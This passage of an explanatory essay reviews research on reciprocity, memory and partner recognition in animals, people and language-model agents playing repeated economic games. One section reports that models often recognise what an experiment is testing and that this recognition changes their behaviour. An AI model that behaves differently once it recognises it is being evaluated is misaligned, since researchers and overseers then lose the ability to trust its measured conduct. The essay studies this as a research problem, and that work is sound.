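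Bin Tareaf found the same kind of error in a bargaining game. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other can refuse. Normally a player who refuses gets nothing, but here they got 40 points, so they should refuse any offer below 40 and accept any above it. Only one of the twelve models used the right cutoff, and it was the only reasoning model. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33, which is close to the cutoff people use in the ordinary game.

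Some models were sensitive to details that carry no information. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. Such large effects were unusual, though. In the three games with enough runs for significance tests, changes in presentation alone made a significant difference in 8 of 71 comparisons.

A model's ability to recite the results of Axelrod's tournaments is poor evidence that it has the capacity, because it doesn't show that the model can use tit-for-tat when the game looks different. The model could still have the capacity if it learned the strategy from text, just as a person would who learned tit-for-tat from a book and then used it with a new neighbour.

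*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models do more than recite, because models from different companies play in very different styles despite presumably being trained on the same literature. But companies also train their models differently, which may explain the different styles. The study's other finding, that Google's Gemini played differently in different circumstances, is better evidence. By contrast, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models did at least as well as tit-for-tat against 240 classical strategies, but adapted worse than people when the environment changed. We would expect this pattern if part of their skill came from familiar examples.

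### Recognising the experiment

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out six rules for studies that use groups of language models to simulate human society. Agents should differ from one another (Profile), react to other agents' actions or the effects of those actions (Interaction), and keep a memory that they update (Memory). The prompt should not push them towards a result (Minimal-Control), and they should not be able to tell what the experiment is about (Unawareness). Researchers should compare the outcome with data on real people, not just with a theory (Realism).

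A September 2026 version applies these rules to 576 studies and finds that 91.1 per cent break at least one rule and only 14 studies meet all six. To test unawareness, the researchers showed the studies' instructions to six recent models, which identified the purpose in 65.2 per cent of cases. In an earlier check of 39 papers, older models did so in 50.8 per cent of cases. Of the studies of cooperation, reciprocity and trust that could be judged, only 29.2 per cent hid their purpose from more than half of the models.

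Recognition can change the result. One of the studies tested whether relationships among three agents settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". In the original set-up, which told the agents who was friendly with whom, 60.7 per cent of the groups settled into such patterns. The figure fell to 34.4 per cent when the agents had to work out who was friendly with whom from conversation.

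A model can recognise a game and also be good at it, just as a chess player can. Bin Tareaf asked models whether they recognised the games, and their answers did not predict how they played. Changing the payoffs is therefore more informative than asking, because a model that has memorised an answer and one that calculates it would then make different moves.

### The model and its records

If a scaffold gives a model a transcript with every earlier round in order and every partner correctly labelled, the model still has to find the relevant lines and use them to choose its move. Doing so shows that the model can use a record of past rounds, but not that it could store the record or label the partners itself.

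Experimenters can measure how much of the work the model does itself by altering the record. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, tests a task with no help on the earlier steps it depends on, with correct results for those steps, and with false results. For reciprocity, an experimenter could compare how a model plays when it keeps its own notes, when it receives a correct transcript, and when it receives a transcript with the partners' moves reversed. If the model improves sharply with the correct transcript, it is bad at keeping records. If it plays the same way with the reversed one, it isn't using the record at all.

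People keep records outside their heads too. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, because he always carries it, consults it easily and trusts what he finds there.

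By that reasoning, a stored transcript is part of an agent's memory, because it is in every prompt and the model normally treats it as true. A partner who defected last week has reason to care whether the agent acts on that information, but not where it is stored. People also rely on diaries and bank statements to know what they owe, so it would be unfair to demand that a model do without such records. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this kind of unfairness under the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation", which means judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. *The PIMMUR Principles* seems to accept external records, since it passes 92.3 per cent of the reciprocity studies it could judge on memory, although the models retain nothing between prompts.

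One argument against counting the transcript as the model's own memory is that Otto writes his own notebook. He decides what to record and when to look it up. In most repeated-game experiments the scaffold controls both, and the model cannot retrieve a round that the scaffold left out. The transcript also doesn't belong to any particular model. If an experimenter switched models halfway through a game, the new model would have the same "memories". Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who cannot solve a maths problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. The model differs from this student because it receives a transcript that is already filled in, rather than a blank page.

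Both sides are right about different things. An agent, meaning the model together with its scaffold, remembers its partners if its records of them reliably affect what it does. The model on its own deserves credit only for using those records, unless it also chooses what to write down and what to look up.

### Failure and inability

Millière and Rathkopf describe several ways a competent model can fail. The answer format may be hard for it, it may have no room to reason, or another process inside it may interfere. In one experiment they cite, models often did worse when asked which of two sentences was grammatical than when researchers checked which sentence the models assigned a higher probability. The models had some grasp of grammar that their answers didn't show. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds that a single wrong answer may come from ambiguous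 wording or software that misreads the reply.

Comprehension questions, such as those Fontana and colleagues put to their models, serve the same purpose as the check that the capuchins failed. If a model gets the rules wrong, the game is not a fair test of reciprocity. Even a model that understands the rules may not cooperate, as when reasoning models free-ride in group games.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that a model can clearly have a capacity that its behaviour in a given setting doesn't show. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups shared out points for ten rounds and then made further choices. After these live games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But when Chen wrote a history in which the groups were sharply divided, the same model responded strongly. The likely explanation is that agents running on Astra had treated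 one another equally, so the live history contained no favouritism for them to respond to.

This argument has a limit, because anyone can explain away a failure by appealing to hidden ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability latent if prompting or directly adjusting the model can bring it out, and absent if the model would need more training. Anyone who claims a latent ability therefore needs to show at least one condition in which it appears, as it did for Astra.

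### What 89 to 95 per cent cooperation means

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked their earlier paper against the raw records of 1,855 games between seven models, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Every game ran for exactly 15 rounds, although they had reported that each lasted a random number of rounds between 7 and 15 and that the players knew the maximum. The prompt gave the current round number but no information about when the game would end.

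The models cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of the moves for which they gave an answer. The games they actually played had no known last round, so a self-interested model facing tit-for-tat would have had good reason to cooperate if it put the chance of another round above 2/3. Under the original description, in which players know the last possible round, the same cooperation would be a striking departure from self-interest, because self-interested players would then have no reason to cooperate in any round.

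The same figure is thus equally compatible with self-interested reciprocity and with cooperating whatever the partner does, since most of the partners were also cooperating. The models exchanged messages before each move, so promises may have helped sustain cooperation. Steady cooperation up to round 15 doesn't show a lack of foresight, because the models had no warning that the game was about to end.

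The audit also found that the software had recorded empty replies as defections. Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, often used up its text allowance before reaching an answer, and it returned nothing in 1,498 of its 1,920 moves. Counting these as defections made cooperation appear to decline to 76 per cent, and the original paper had credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing". Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn that claim. Testing whether the models were responding to their partners would require scripted opponents, which they leave to future work.

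## Remembering past encounters

To play tit-for-tat, a player has to remember only what each partner did last time, but memory can still fail. Working memory, the short-term store that people use while doing a task, has a capacity of about four to seven items. Memories also fade with time, which is called decay, and disrupt one another, which is called interference. If someone has dealt with ten people since she last met Ulrich, those encounters can make it harder to recall what he did. She may also confuse his latest move with his earlier ones.

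People also keep different kinds of memory from an encounter. Someone who remembers the event knows that a colleague borrowed ten pounds on Tuesday and hasn't paid it back, while someone who has kept only a general impression knows that the colleague is unreliable, but perhaps not why. A general impression is enough for attitudinal reciprocity. But only a memory of the event lets someone work out what the colleague owes, or change their mind when they learn that he has been in hospital all week.

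A single exchange can affect whom a raven chooses to trade with a month later. In a 2017 experiment, Thomas Bugnyar, Mathias Osvath and colleagues let ravens trade bread for cheese, which they prefer, with two people. One person completed the trade, while the other took the bread and ate the cheese. Two days later, and again after a month, the ravens preferred to trade with the fair person. They may have remembered the trade, but a tag marking each person as good or bad would explain their choice just as well.

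As described earlier, rats mainly go by a partner's latest behaviour. Schweinfurth and Call argue that forgetting does not explain this, since rats can remember several partners and unique events despite long delays. An animal may therefore not use everything it remembers when it reciprocates.

### How forgetting changes what people do

Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind tested how a memory load affects reciprocity in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1998). Students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and half of them had to search for matching pairs among 32 cards between rounds. Students without the card task seemed to use a strategy that depended on the last two rounds. Those with the task still reciprocated, but they seemed to use a simpler strategy, close to tit-for-tat, that depended only on the last round.

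Later experiments suggest that the hard part is replacing old information with new. People's strategy in the prisoner's dilemma got worse when a second task made them keep updating what they held in memory, but not when the task only made them hold on to information. However, Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016), in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, used a version of the game in which players moved one after the other and found that a memory load did not affect how people cooperated or what they remembered about their partners.

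Stevens and Hauser had argued that memory limits reciprocity in animals. Stevens and other colleagues measured those limits in people in *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (2011). The 216 participants each tracked five, 10 or 15 simulated partners. They saw a photograph of each partner with a name and a move, such as "Ulrich cooperates". When a partner reappeared, participants had to recall his last move, and they earned five cents for each correct answer. They then saw his new move.

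With five partners, people gave the wrong answer 9.5 per cent of the time. With 10 the figure was 22.5 per cent, and with 15 it was 24 per cent. Since guessing would be wrong half the time, people with 10 or more partners were in effect guessing on nearly half the trials. Most errors came from interference by other partners. When the same partner appeared twice in a row, the error rate stayed below 10 per cent, but a single encounter with someone else in between doubled it. In a curve fitted to the larger groups, the chance of an error after *n* other encounters is 1 − 0.92(1 + *n*)^−0.08, which gives 8 per cent for none and 23 per cent for nine. People who met each partner 15 times did no worse than people who met each partner five times, so a partner's own earlier moves caused little interference.

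These errors are a serious problem for tit-for-tat. A player who misremembers 22.5 per cent of moves has only about an 8 per cent chance of recalling ten in a row correctly, and each cooperative move she remembers as a defection can start a run of retaliation. The researchers simulated a population of 99 players using nine strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Each player met ten partners for ten rounds, and the more successful strategies spread. Cooperation did not survive at the participants' error rates.

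The task was harder than real life in one respect. The partners' moves were random, so a participant could not learn that Ulrich usually cooperates and rely on that when she forgot his last move. Some participants reduced the memory load by memorising only the cooperators and assuming that everyone else had defected, or by imagining the cooperators as members of their gang.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cooperation* describes a later simulation in which players who forgot the last round relied on earlier ones. The institute compares this to someone who can't remember who bought the last round of drinks but remembers that her friend helped her move house. Forgetting still slowed the spread of cooperation, but less so when players interacted mostly with a few partners.

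Forgetting can also make people more cooperative. In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* (Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues, 2024), 83 people played a prisoner's dilemma with a changing group of up to five partners, meeting one partner on each of 180 trials. The partners were computer programs, but participants thought they were the other people in the session. Participants copied a partner's previous move 70 per cent of the time. As the group grew, they copied less often but cooperated more.

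The researchers explain this with a model in which a person's confidence in her memory of a partner's last move decays as ½ + ½ × 0.638^*d*, where *d* is the number of trials since they met. Her confidence is 82 per cent after one trial and 55 per cent after five, which is close to chance. The less sure she is, the less weight she gives to reciprocity and the more she follows her usual tendency. For most participants that tendency was to cooperate, so forgetting made them more forgiving.

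This model fitted the choices slightly better than the alternatives, including one in which larger groups simply make people kinder. However, people cooperated a little less after a longer gap since the last meeting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they cooperate by default when they forget. The researchers also excluded four people who almost always defected, and forgetting might make such people even less cooperative.

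### Giving people a fixed record

In these experiments, nobody could know exactly what a participant remembered. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, avoided this problem by giving participants a written record. In their study, 368 students played 150 rounds in anonymous groups of eight, paired at random in each round. Before choosing, a student saw what she and her current partner had done in their last zero to four meetings, depending on the condition. Her own memory was of little use because she did not know which of the seven others she was facing. The record worked much like the history window in a language model's prompt.

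Students with no record cooperated about half the time at first, but about 10 per cent of the time by the end. With any record, cooperation recovered and ended above 50 per cent. It was highest, at about 60 per cent, when students saw two past rounds. Cooperation with two rounds was significantly higher than with no record or four rounds, but not significantly different from cooperation with one or three.

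Ma and colleagues think that a longer record has two opposite effects. It makes cooperating pairs more stable, because a partner who has cooperated four times looks more reliable than one who has cooperated once. But it also keeps old defections in view, and the students gave those more weight than acts of cooperation. In the model that the researchers fitted, a student cooperates with probability

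(*n*/*L*)^(0.097*L*) × (1 − 0.3^*L*),

where *L* is the number of rounds shown and *n* is the number in which the partner cooperated. If the partner always cooperated, the probability rises from 91 per cent with two rounds to 99 per cent with four. If he cooperated half the time, it falls from 80 to 76 per cent. A longer record therefore helps a partner with a clean history and harms one with a mixed history.

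Theoretical models give conflicting results on whether short memories help cooperation. In *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel simulated players on a network and found a case in which societies with very limited memory cooperated more. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* reports the opposite result for another kind of memory. Simulated players who judged their strategies only by their latest payoff came to use less forgiving ones.

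### Longer records for language models

*The Memory Curse*, published in May 2026, did with language models what Ma and colleagues had done with students, but used much longer records. It tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Google's Gemma-3-12B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B, Mistral-7B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each model played copies of itself for up to 500 rounds, with a history window of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. Every combination was run three times.

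The models played four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 300, 200, 100 and 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each chose whether to keep one point or put it into a pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.5 and shared it equally. A player got back only half of each point contributed, but if all three contributed, each ended up with 1.5.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points. If the claims matched, both got that amount. If not, both got the lower amount, plus 2 for the lower claimant and minus 2 for the higher one. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.
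- In the trust game, mutual cooperation paid 10 points each and mutual defection paid 4. One player could earn 20 by defecting on a cooperator, who then got nothing. The other player had less temptation, because defecting on a cooperator paid only 6.

The prompt listed each past round with everyone's moves and the resulting points. It also gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and the aim of earning as much as possible in the long run. The models then wrote out their reasoning and chose a move. With these payoffs, both thresholds for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma are 1/2, so self-interested players have ample reason to cooperate when the chance is 99 per cent.

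Without any history, most models cooperated rarely. A record of one or two rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, as it had for the students. Beyond two rounds, the results split. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation was lower with 80 rounds than with two. In the other ten it stayed high, mostly above 95 per cent. These are some of the cooperation rates, in per cent:

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
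|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
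| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 25.9 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 8.0 |

The size of the fall varied widely. Mistral-7B lost only three points in the trust game, while GPT-OSS-120B lost 85. A model could also hold steady in one game and fall sharply in another, so the result is not a general inability to handle long prompts. GPT-OSS-20B's biggest drop in the prisoner's dilemma, from 84.9 to 36.2 per cent cooperation, came between three rounds of history and five, and five lines of history are not a long text for any of these models.

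Five of the seven models cooperated almost all the time in the prisoner's dilemma at every memory window from one round to 80. This is limited evidence of resilience because each model played against a copy of itself. When both copies cooperate from the start, a longer window contains almost no defections for them to react to, so the result does not show that they would forgive a partner who had defected.

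In the traveller's dilemma, the cooperation rate exaggerates the damage. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation fell from 88.9 to 8 per cent, but its average earnings fell only from 4.85 to 3.97 points a round. The two copies had probably settled on claiming 4 instead of 5, which reduces earnings slightly but counts as no cooperation. Earnings fell more in the trust game, where Gemma-3-12B's cooperation dropped from 51.2 to 9.5 per cent and its earnings from 8.59 to 5.19 points.

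### Why longer records reduced cooperation

One possible explanation, suggested by the human experiments, is that the models lost track of a long history. *The Memory Curse* tested this by changing the contents of the record while keeping its length at 80 rounds. In the trust game, the researchers kept the two latest rounds and replaced the other 78 with invented ones in which both players cooperated.

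Cooperation rose in all five models tested. It went from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B, from 2.2 to 87.9 in Llama-4-Scout-17B and from 9.5 to 84 in Gemma-3-12B. It rose less in GPT-OSS-20B (3.4 to 36.3 per cent) and Mistral-7B (34.8 to 45.4). When half of the 80 rounds were real, most of the gain disappeared. Length alone therefore cannot explain the collapse.

The models also cooperated more when given two real rounds and 78 invented ones than when given only two real rounds. With only the two real rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated about half the time. So a long record does not in itself reduce cooperation, and a long record of cooperation increases it. Ma and colleagues' model predicts the same for people.

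Another test paired agents that saw different numbers of past rounds. In the trust game, the agent that saw two rounds cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points more often than its partner, which saw 80. Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 32.3 per cent of the time when it saw two rounds and 4.2 per cent when it saw 80. But the agent that saw two rounds was always player one, and the two roles have different payoffs, so the role may explain part of the gap.

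All players in the public goods game have the same payoffs, which makes it a fairer test. When one short-window agent played with two long-window agents, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 37.7 per cent of the time with the short window and 5 per cent with the long one. Mistral-7B's rates were 70.6 and 48.8 per cent. For the other three models, the gap was about five points or less. Llama-4-Scout-17B's mixed groups cooperated about 90 per cent of the time, more than groups in which every agent had a short window (82.6 per cent) or a long one (45.8 per cent). This result does not fit the description in *The Memory Curse* of distrust spreading from long-memory agents to the rest of the group.

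### Lost foresight or a repeated pattern?

*The Memory Curse* argues that past defections crowd out reasoning about the future. It measures this by counting forward-looking terms, such as "future", "long-term" and "encourage", and terms such as "risk", "retaliate" and "pattern" in the models' written reasoning. With 80 rounds of history, forward-looking terms made up half of the words counted in the settings where cooperation held, and about a third in the others. In another count, GPT-OSS-20B used words about cooperation 57 per cent less with 80 rounds of history than with two. It also used words about betrayal and risk slightly less, which suggests that it had not become more suspicious.

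These counts can't show which came first. The forward-looking list includes "maintain cooperation" and "continue cooperating", which make sense only if there is cooperation to continue. A model whose partner has defected for 50 rounds will naturally use these phrases less, whatever caused the defections.

A simpler explanation is that the models are continuing the pattern in the prompt. Developers first train language models to predict the next piece of a text, and 80 lines of mutual defection in a prompt make another defection a likely continuation. *The Memory Curse* itself suggests that a build-up of defections in the prompt skews the model's choice. In round 500 of one public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's "reasoning" was just the previous round's line copied from the record, and the model then defected.

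The replaced-history test fits both explanations, because a made-up history of cooperation would encourage forward-looking reasoning and also give the model a cooperative pattern to continue. It also fits a third explanation, that the model draws a sensible conclusion from the evidence. In round 256 of a trust game, Gemma-3-12B wrote that its partner kept defecting and that it would keep defecting too, to secure 4 points a round, which is the right decision if the partner will never change.

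Giving up on cooperation is a mistake only if the partner might respond to an offer. In the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, a player who offers cooperation to a defector loses 100 points in that round. If the offer restores mutual cooperation, she gains 100 points in every later round, and with a 99 per cent chance that the game continues after each round, she can expect 99 such rounds. The offer is therefore worth making if it has more than a 1-in-99 chance of success. Since each agent was playing a copy of itself that also stood to gain, some of the models probably gave up too soon.

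Removing the written reasoning should help separate the explanations, because a model that only continues a pattern does not need to reason first. When the researchers told the models to give only their move, most cooperated more at the longest window. The largest difference was in the trust game, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time without written reasoning and 6.9 per cent with it. *The Memory Curse* concludes that reasoning makes the problem worse, because models use it to list past defections and justify retaliation.

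This comparison is flawed because each pair of agents created its own history, so the agents with and without reasoning had different records. Llama-3.3-70B without reasoning cooperated throughout, and its record contained only cooperation. It may have been continuing that pattern, and nobody knows how it would have responded to a record full of defections.

Removing the reasoning did not always help. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 96.8 per cent with two rounds to 25.3 per cent with 80, and GPT-OSS-120B's in the trust game fell from 90.6 to 1.6 per cent. OpenAI trained both models to reason before answering, so an instruction to give only the move may not have stopped them from reasoning. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B never contributed in the public goods game at eight of the nine windows. Its steady behaviour came from ignoring its partners' moves rather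 than from forgiving them.

The researchers also tried to restore forward-looking reasoning by training. They collected written reasoning from six models playing the public goods game, selected 1,751 examples that focused on the future, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on them. At the 80-round window, its cooperation in that game rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent. It also rose in games outside the training data, from 85.3 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8 to 100 in the trust game and from 16.6 to 95.9 in the traveller's dilemma.

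The cooperative option had a different name in the traveller's dilemma, so the model had not just learned to repeat a label. But it may have learned to cooperate regardless of its reasoning. The researchers chose the examples for their style, not their final move, yet 98 per cent ended in cooperation. The adjusted model then played copies of itself, which also cooperated. Without a test against a defector, there is no way to tell whether it had become a better reciprocator or an unconditional cooperator.

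Together, the tests show that the content of the record causes the collapse, but not how it does so. A better test would give every model the same invented history, in which both players mostly defected but the partner answered each cooperative move by cooperating. A model that continues the pattern would defect, while one that plans ahead would try cooperating again because it had worked every time.

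Whichever explanation is right, the models had almost the opposite problem from people. People in the memory experiments wanted to give the right answer but could not recall it, while many of the models cooperated less because they could see every past move. *The Memory Curse* compares its findings with those of Ma and colleagues, which it takes as evidence that an excessively long memory makes people hold grudges. But the students in that study never saw more than four past rounds, so their results do not show what people would do if they saw 80.

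### Stronger models and selective records

All seven models in *The Memory Curse* are small or mid-sized, and much stronger ones are now in use. The results are also limited because the models played copies of themselves. Two copies are likely to respond to a defection in the same way, so a model that tends to retaliate faces an opponent that does too. Results varied widely between runs. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2 per cent cooperation in the traveller's dilemma with 40 rounds of history, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points, which suggests that some runs cooperated almost throughout and others hardly at all.

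Even small models can keep cooperating when given a long record of past rounds. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, the prompt for a fixed partner listed every earlier round of a 100-round game. Google's Gemma 7B still cooperated 93 per cent of the time, while Microsoft's Phi Mini cooperated only 28 per cent. The prompt described the history as "for reference only, not a rule to follow", which may have reduced its influence on the models' choices. The study did not compare histories of different lengths, so it can't show whether Phi Mini would have cooperated more with a shorter one.

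Instead of giving the model a full transcript, an agent's scaffold could have it summarise the history or let it look up particular rounds when needed. *The Memory Curse* proposes testing both next, along with selective forgetting. A summary containing only "this partner usually defects" would be a tag, and it might discourage cooperation as much as 80 lines of defections do. A more useful summary might add that the partner had returned every offer of cooperation, which is easy to miss in a long list of moves.

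Leaving out the defections would be riskier. The invented histories restored cooperation by giving the models false information about their partners, and an agent with such a record would keep trusting someone who had exploited it for 78 rounds. Zajkowski and colleagues' participants seem to have handled the problem differently, reciprocating when they were sure of a partner's last move and falling back on their usual tendency when they were not. An agent could do something similar by recording recent moves in full and marking older ones as less reliable evidence of what the partner would do next.

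## Recognising partners and keeping their records apart

A record of past moves helps only if the player knows whose moves they were. People who track ten partners often confuse one partner's moves with another's, even when each partner has a name and a photograph.

Individual recognition means telling one individual apart from all others and knowing it again later. Recognising a class, such as relatives, group members or familiar animals, is easier because it doesn't require knowing which individual it is. Class recognition can produce behaviour that looks like reciprocity. An animal that feeds every familiar individual and no strangers will mostly feed those that have fed it, because they are familiar, but it will also keep feeding a familiar cheat.

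Direct and indirect reciprocity require recognising individuals, while generalised reciprocity does not. Even when recognition is required, a helper's record of its partners can be very simple. Stevens and Duque describe a 2006 simulation in which players remembered only cooperators and helped only individuals they recognised. This was enough to maintain cooperation.

An animal can use a fixed location instead of recognising its partner. Some reef fish return to the same spot to have the same cleaner fish remove their parasites, so they need to remember only the place. The pied flycatchers may likewise have helped the right pair by remembering which nest the help came from. An animal with only one partner doesn't need recognition either, because every favour must come from that partner.

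Paper wasps are a well-tested case of recognition without such aids. Their faces vary a good deal, and in 2002 Elizabeth Tibbetts published an experiment in which she painted over some wasps' facial markings. Nest mates were more aggressive to these wasps than to others she had painted without changing their pattern, but the aggression faded as the nest mates got used to the new faces. A wasp could do this just by sorting faces into known and unknown, whereas direct reciprocity with several partners requires an animal to tell known individuals apart.

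### Rats with four partners

*Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* describes an experiment in which rats could not use familiarity to tell helpers from non-helpers. Twenty-four female rats each met four new partners, one a day for seven minutes. In one version, the first three partners fed the rat and the fourth did not. In the other, only the fourth fed it. On the fifth day, the rat met one of the four again and could feed it by pulling a stick. Every rat went through both versions, 15 days apart, and the partner it met again came from the same day of the sequence both times. Each rat could therefore feed one helper and one non-helper after the same delay, which ranged from one to four days across rats.

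Of the 24 rats, 21 gave more food to the helper. The rats typically started pulling after 7 seconds for a helper and 107 seconds for a non-helper, and the researchers' statistical model implies that non-helpers got a little over a third as much food as helpers. Neither the length of the delay nor the behaviour of the rat's most recent partner made a significant difference. A rat that applied the generalised rule to its latest experience would usually have given more to the non-helper.

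The experiment is less conclusive about whether rats remember individual partners or go by their average experience. A rat going by its average would be generous after meeting three helpers and one non-helper. Most rats in that version were then tested with a helper, so both explanations predict generosity. Only results from the six rats that met their fourth partner again can help us tell these explanations apart. The rats distinguished helpers from non-helpers about equally well whichever day they had met them, which suggests that these six behaved like the rest, but six is a small sample.

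Rats also gave more to partners that had given them more, with a correlation of 0.49, and typically returned 1.5 oat flakes fewer than they had received. This qualifies the earlier finding that rats don't match amounts. However, the experimenters had picked the keenest pullers in training as helpers and the least keen as non-helpers, so the two kinds of partner may also have behaved differently on the fifth day, and the rats may have responded partly to that.

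Wild rats sometimes live in groups of more than 150, so four partners is a small number to test. Nobody knows how many partners a rat could have before it started to mix them up.

### What repeated games ask of a model

How much recognition a language model has to do depends on its scaffold. The model may have to:

- read a partner's name in the prompt
- find that partner's record among several
- recognise a partner from its behaviour or style when the name is missing or false.

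Suppose an agent buys stock for a shop. It reads that an offer comes from Supplier 4 and, among its notes on twenty suppliers, finds the one about Supplier 4's late delivery. A month later, it might notice that a new supplier, Supplier 21, haggles exactly as Supplier 4 did.

Most standard repeated games don't require a model to recognise partners or keep their records apart. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* gives the other player's number, says the player stays the same throughout, and lists the past rounds. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) also gives the opponent's name and the history. With only one partner and one record, a model can ignore the name and still play tit-for-tat perfectly.

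More players do not always make the test harder. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), nine open-weight models played the prisoner's dilemma on a network, but each choice applied to all of an agent's neighbours, so an agent could not cooperate with one and defect on another, however well it remembered them. *SODE* (2026) paired five agents for ten-round matches and hid their identities. Between matches, the agents saw only how often cooperation and defection had occurred overall. They could reciprocate directly within a match, but across matches they were limited to generalised reciprocity at most.

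In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated about half as often when their partners kept changing. Phi Mini's cooperation instead rose from 28 to 50 per cent, and the largest fall among the models was Gemma 7B's, from 93 to 88 per cent. These models made little sensible use of the statement that their partner would change. The comparison does not test recognition, because no identifiable partner ever came back. The supposedly changing partner also had no memory, while the fixed one did, and this difference may have affected the results.

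### Several partners at once

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) gave agents several partners to keep track of. Five agents negotiated the details of projects, such as where to build something and how much to spend. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The same five played 20 games. After each game, an agent read the transcript and updated a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the other four. Only these scores carried over, so an agent that attributed one partner's behaviour to another would take the mistake into the next game.

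The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning. By the fifth game, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments, depending on the model and the scoring method, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The models could evidently work out from a long transcript who had done what. But the scaffold made the rest of the task easier. It stored each score under a permanent name and gave each voter the score of the party that had made the proposal, so the voter did not have to find the right record.

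The agents made poor use of these scores. Agents given only the scores did not reach agreement significantly more often than agents with no scores. Adding instructions on how to use trust in proposals and votes raised Grok's agreement rate to 9 to 23 percentage points above that of agents with no scores. Sarker and colleagues then gave Grok the instructions along with scores it had formed without the instructions. This raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points in one of the two settings, so those scores were already good enough. Gemini formed the most accurate scores but gained less from them than Grok did.

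In a control that comes close to mixing up the records, the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers but kept the instructions. Agreement no longer differed significantly from agreement without scores. The benefit therefore depended on attaching informative scores to the right parties. A more direct test would be to swap two partners' real scores and check whether the agent began treating each partner as it had treated the other.

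Group chats are harder, because people in them discuss one another and change their minds. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory systems keep track of who believes what in simulated group conversations, and concluded that the problem is far from solved. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) describes typical errors, such as treating one member's opinion as the whole group's or letting a group rule overwrite one person's exception. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), which concerns recordings of meetings, points out that misattributing a word can attach a promise to the wrong person, whereas missing it only loses information. If a reciprocating agent puts Ann's defection in Ben's record, it punishes Ben and carries on helping Ann.

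Real conversations show the same gap between having a record and using it. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) draws on 80,299 messages from 50 groups that shared an assistant. The best memory system recalled facts roughly as well as a model given the whole chat, but was far worse at using them to help, especially when the facts came from several people or conflicted. None of these conversation benchmarks measures cooperation.

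### Reputations in Avalon

Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, let agents form their own impressions of one another. Five agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, played 50 games of Avalon under the names Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve. In each game, three players are good and two are secretly evil. A leader proposes a team for each mission, everyone votes on the team, and evil players on the mission can sabotage it. After each game, the software revealed all the roles, and each agent wrote notes on the other four. In later games, each agent received its own notes, stored by player name.

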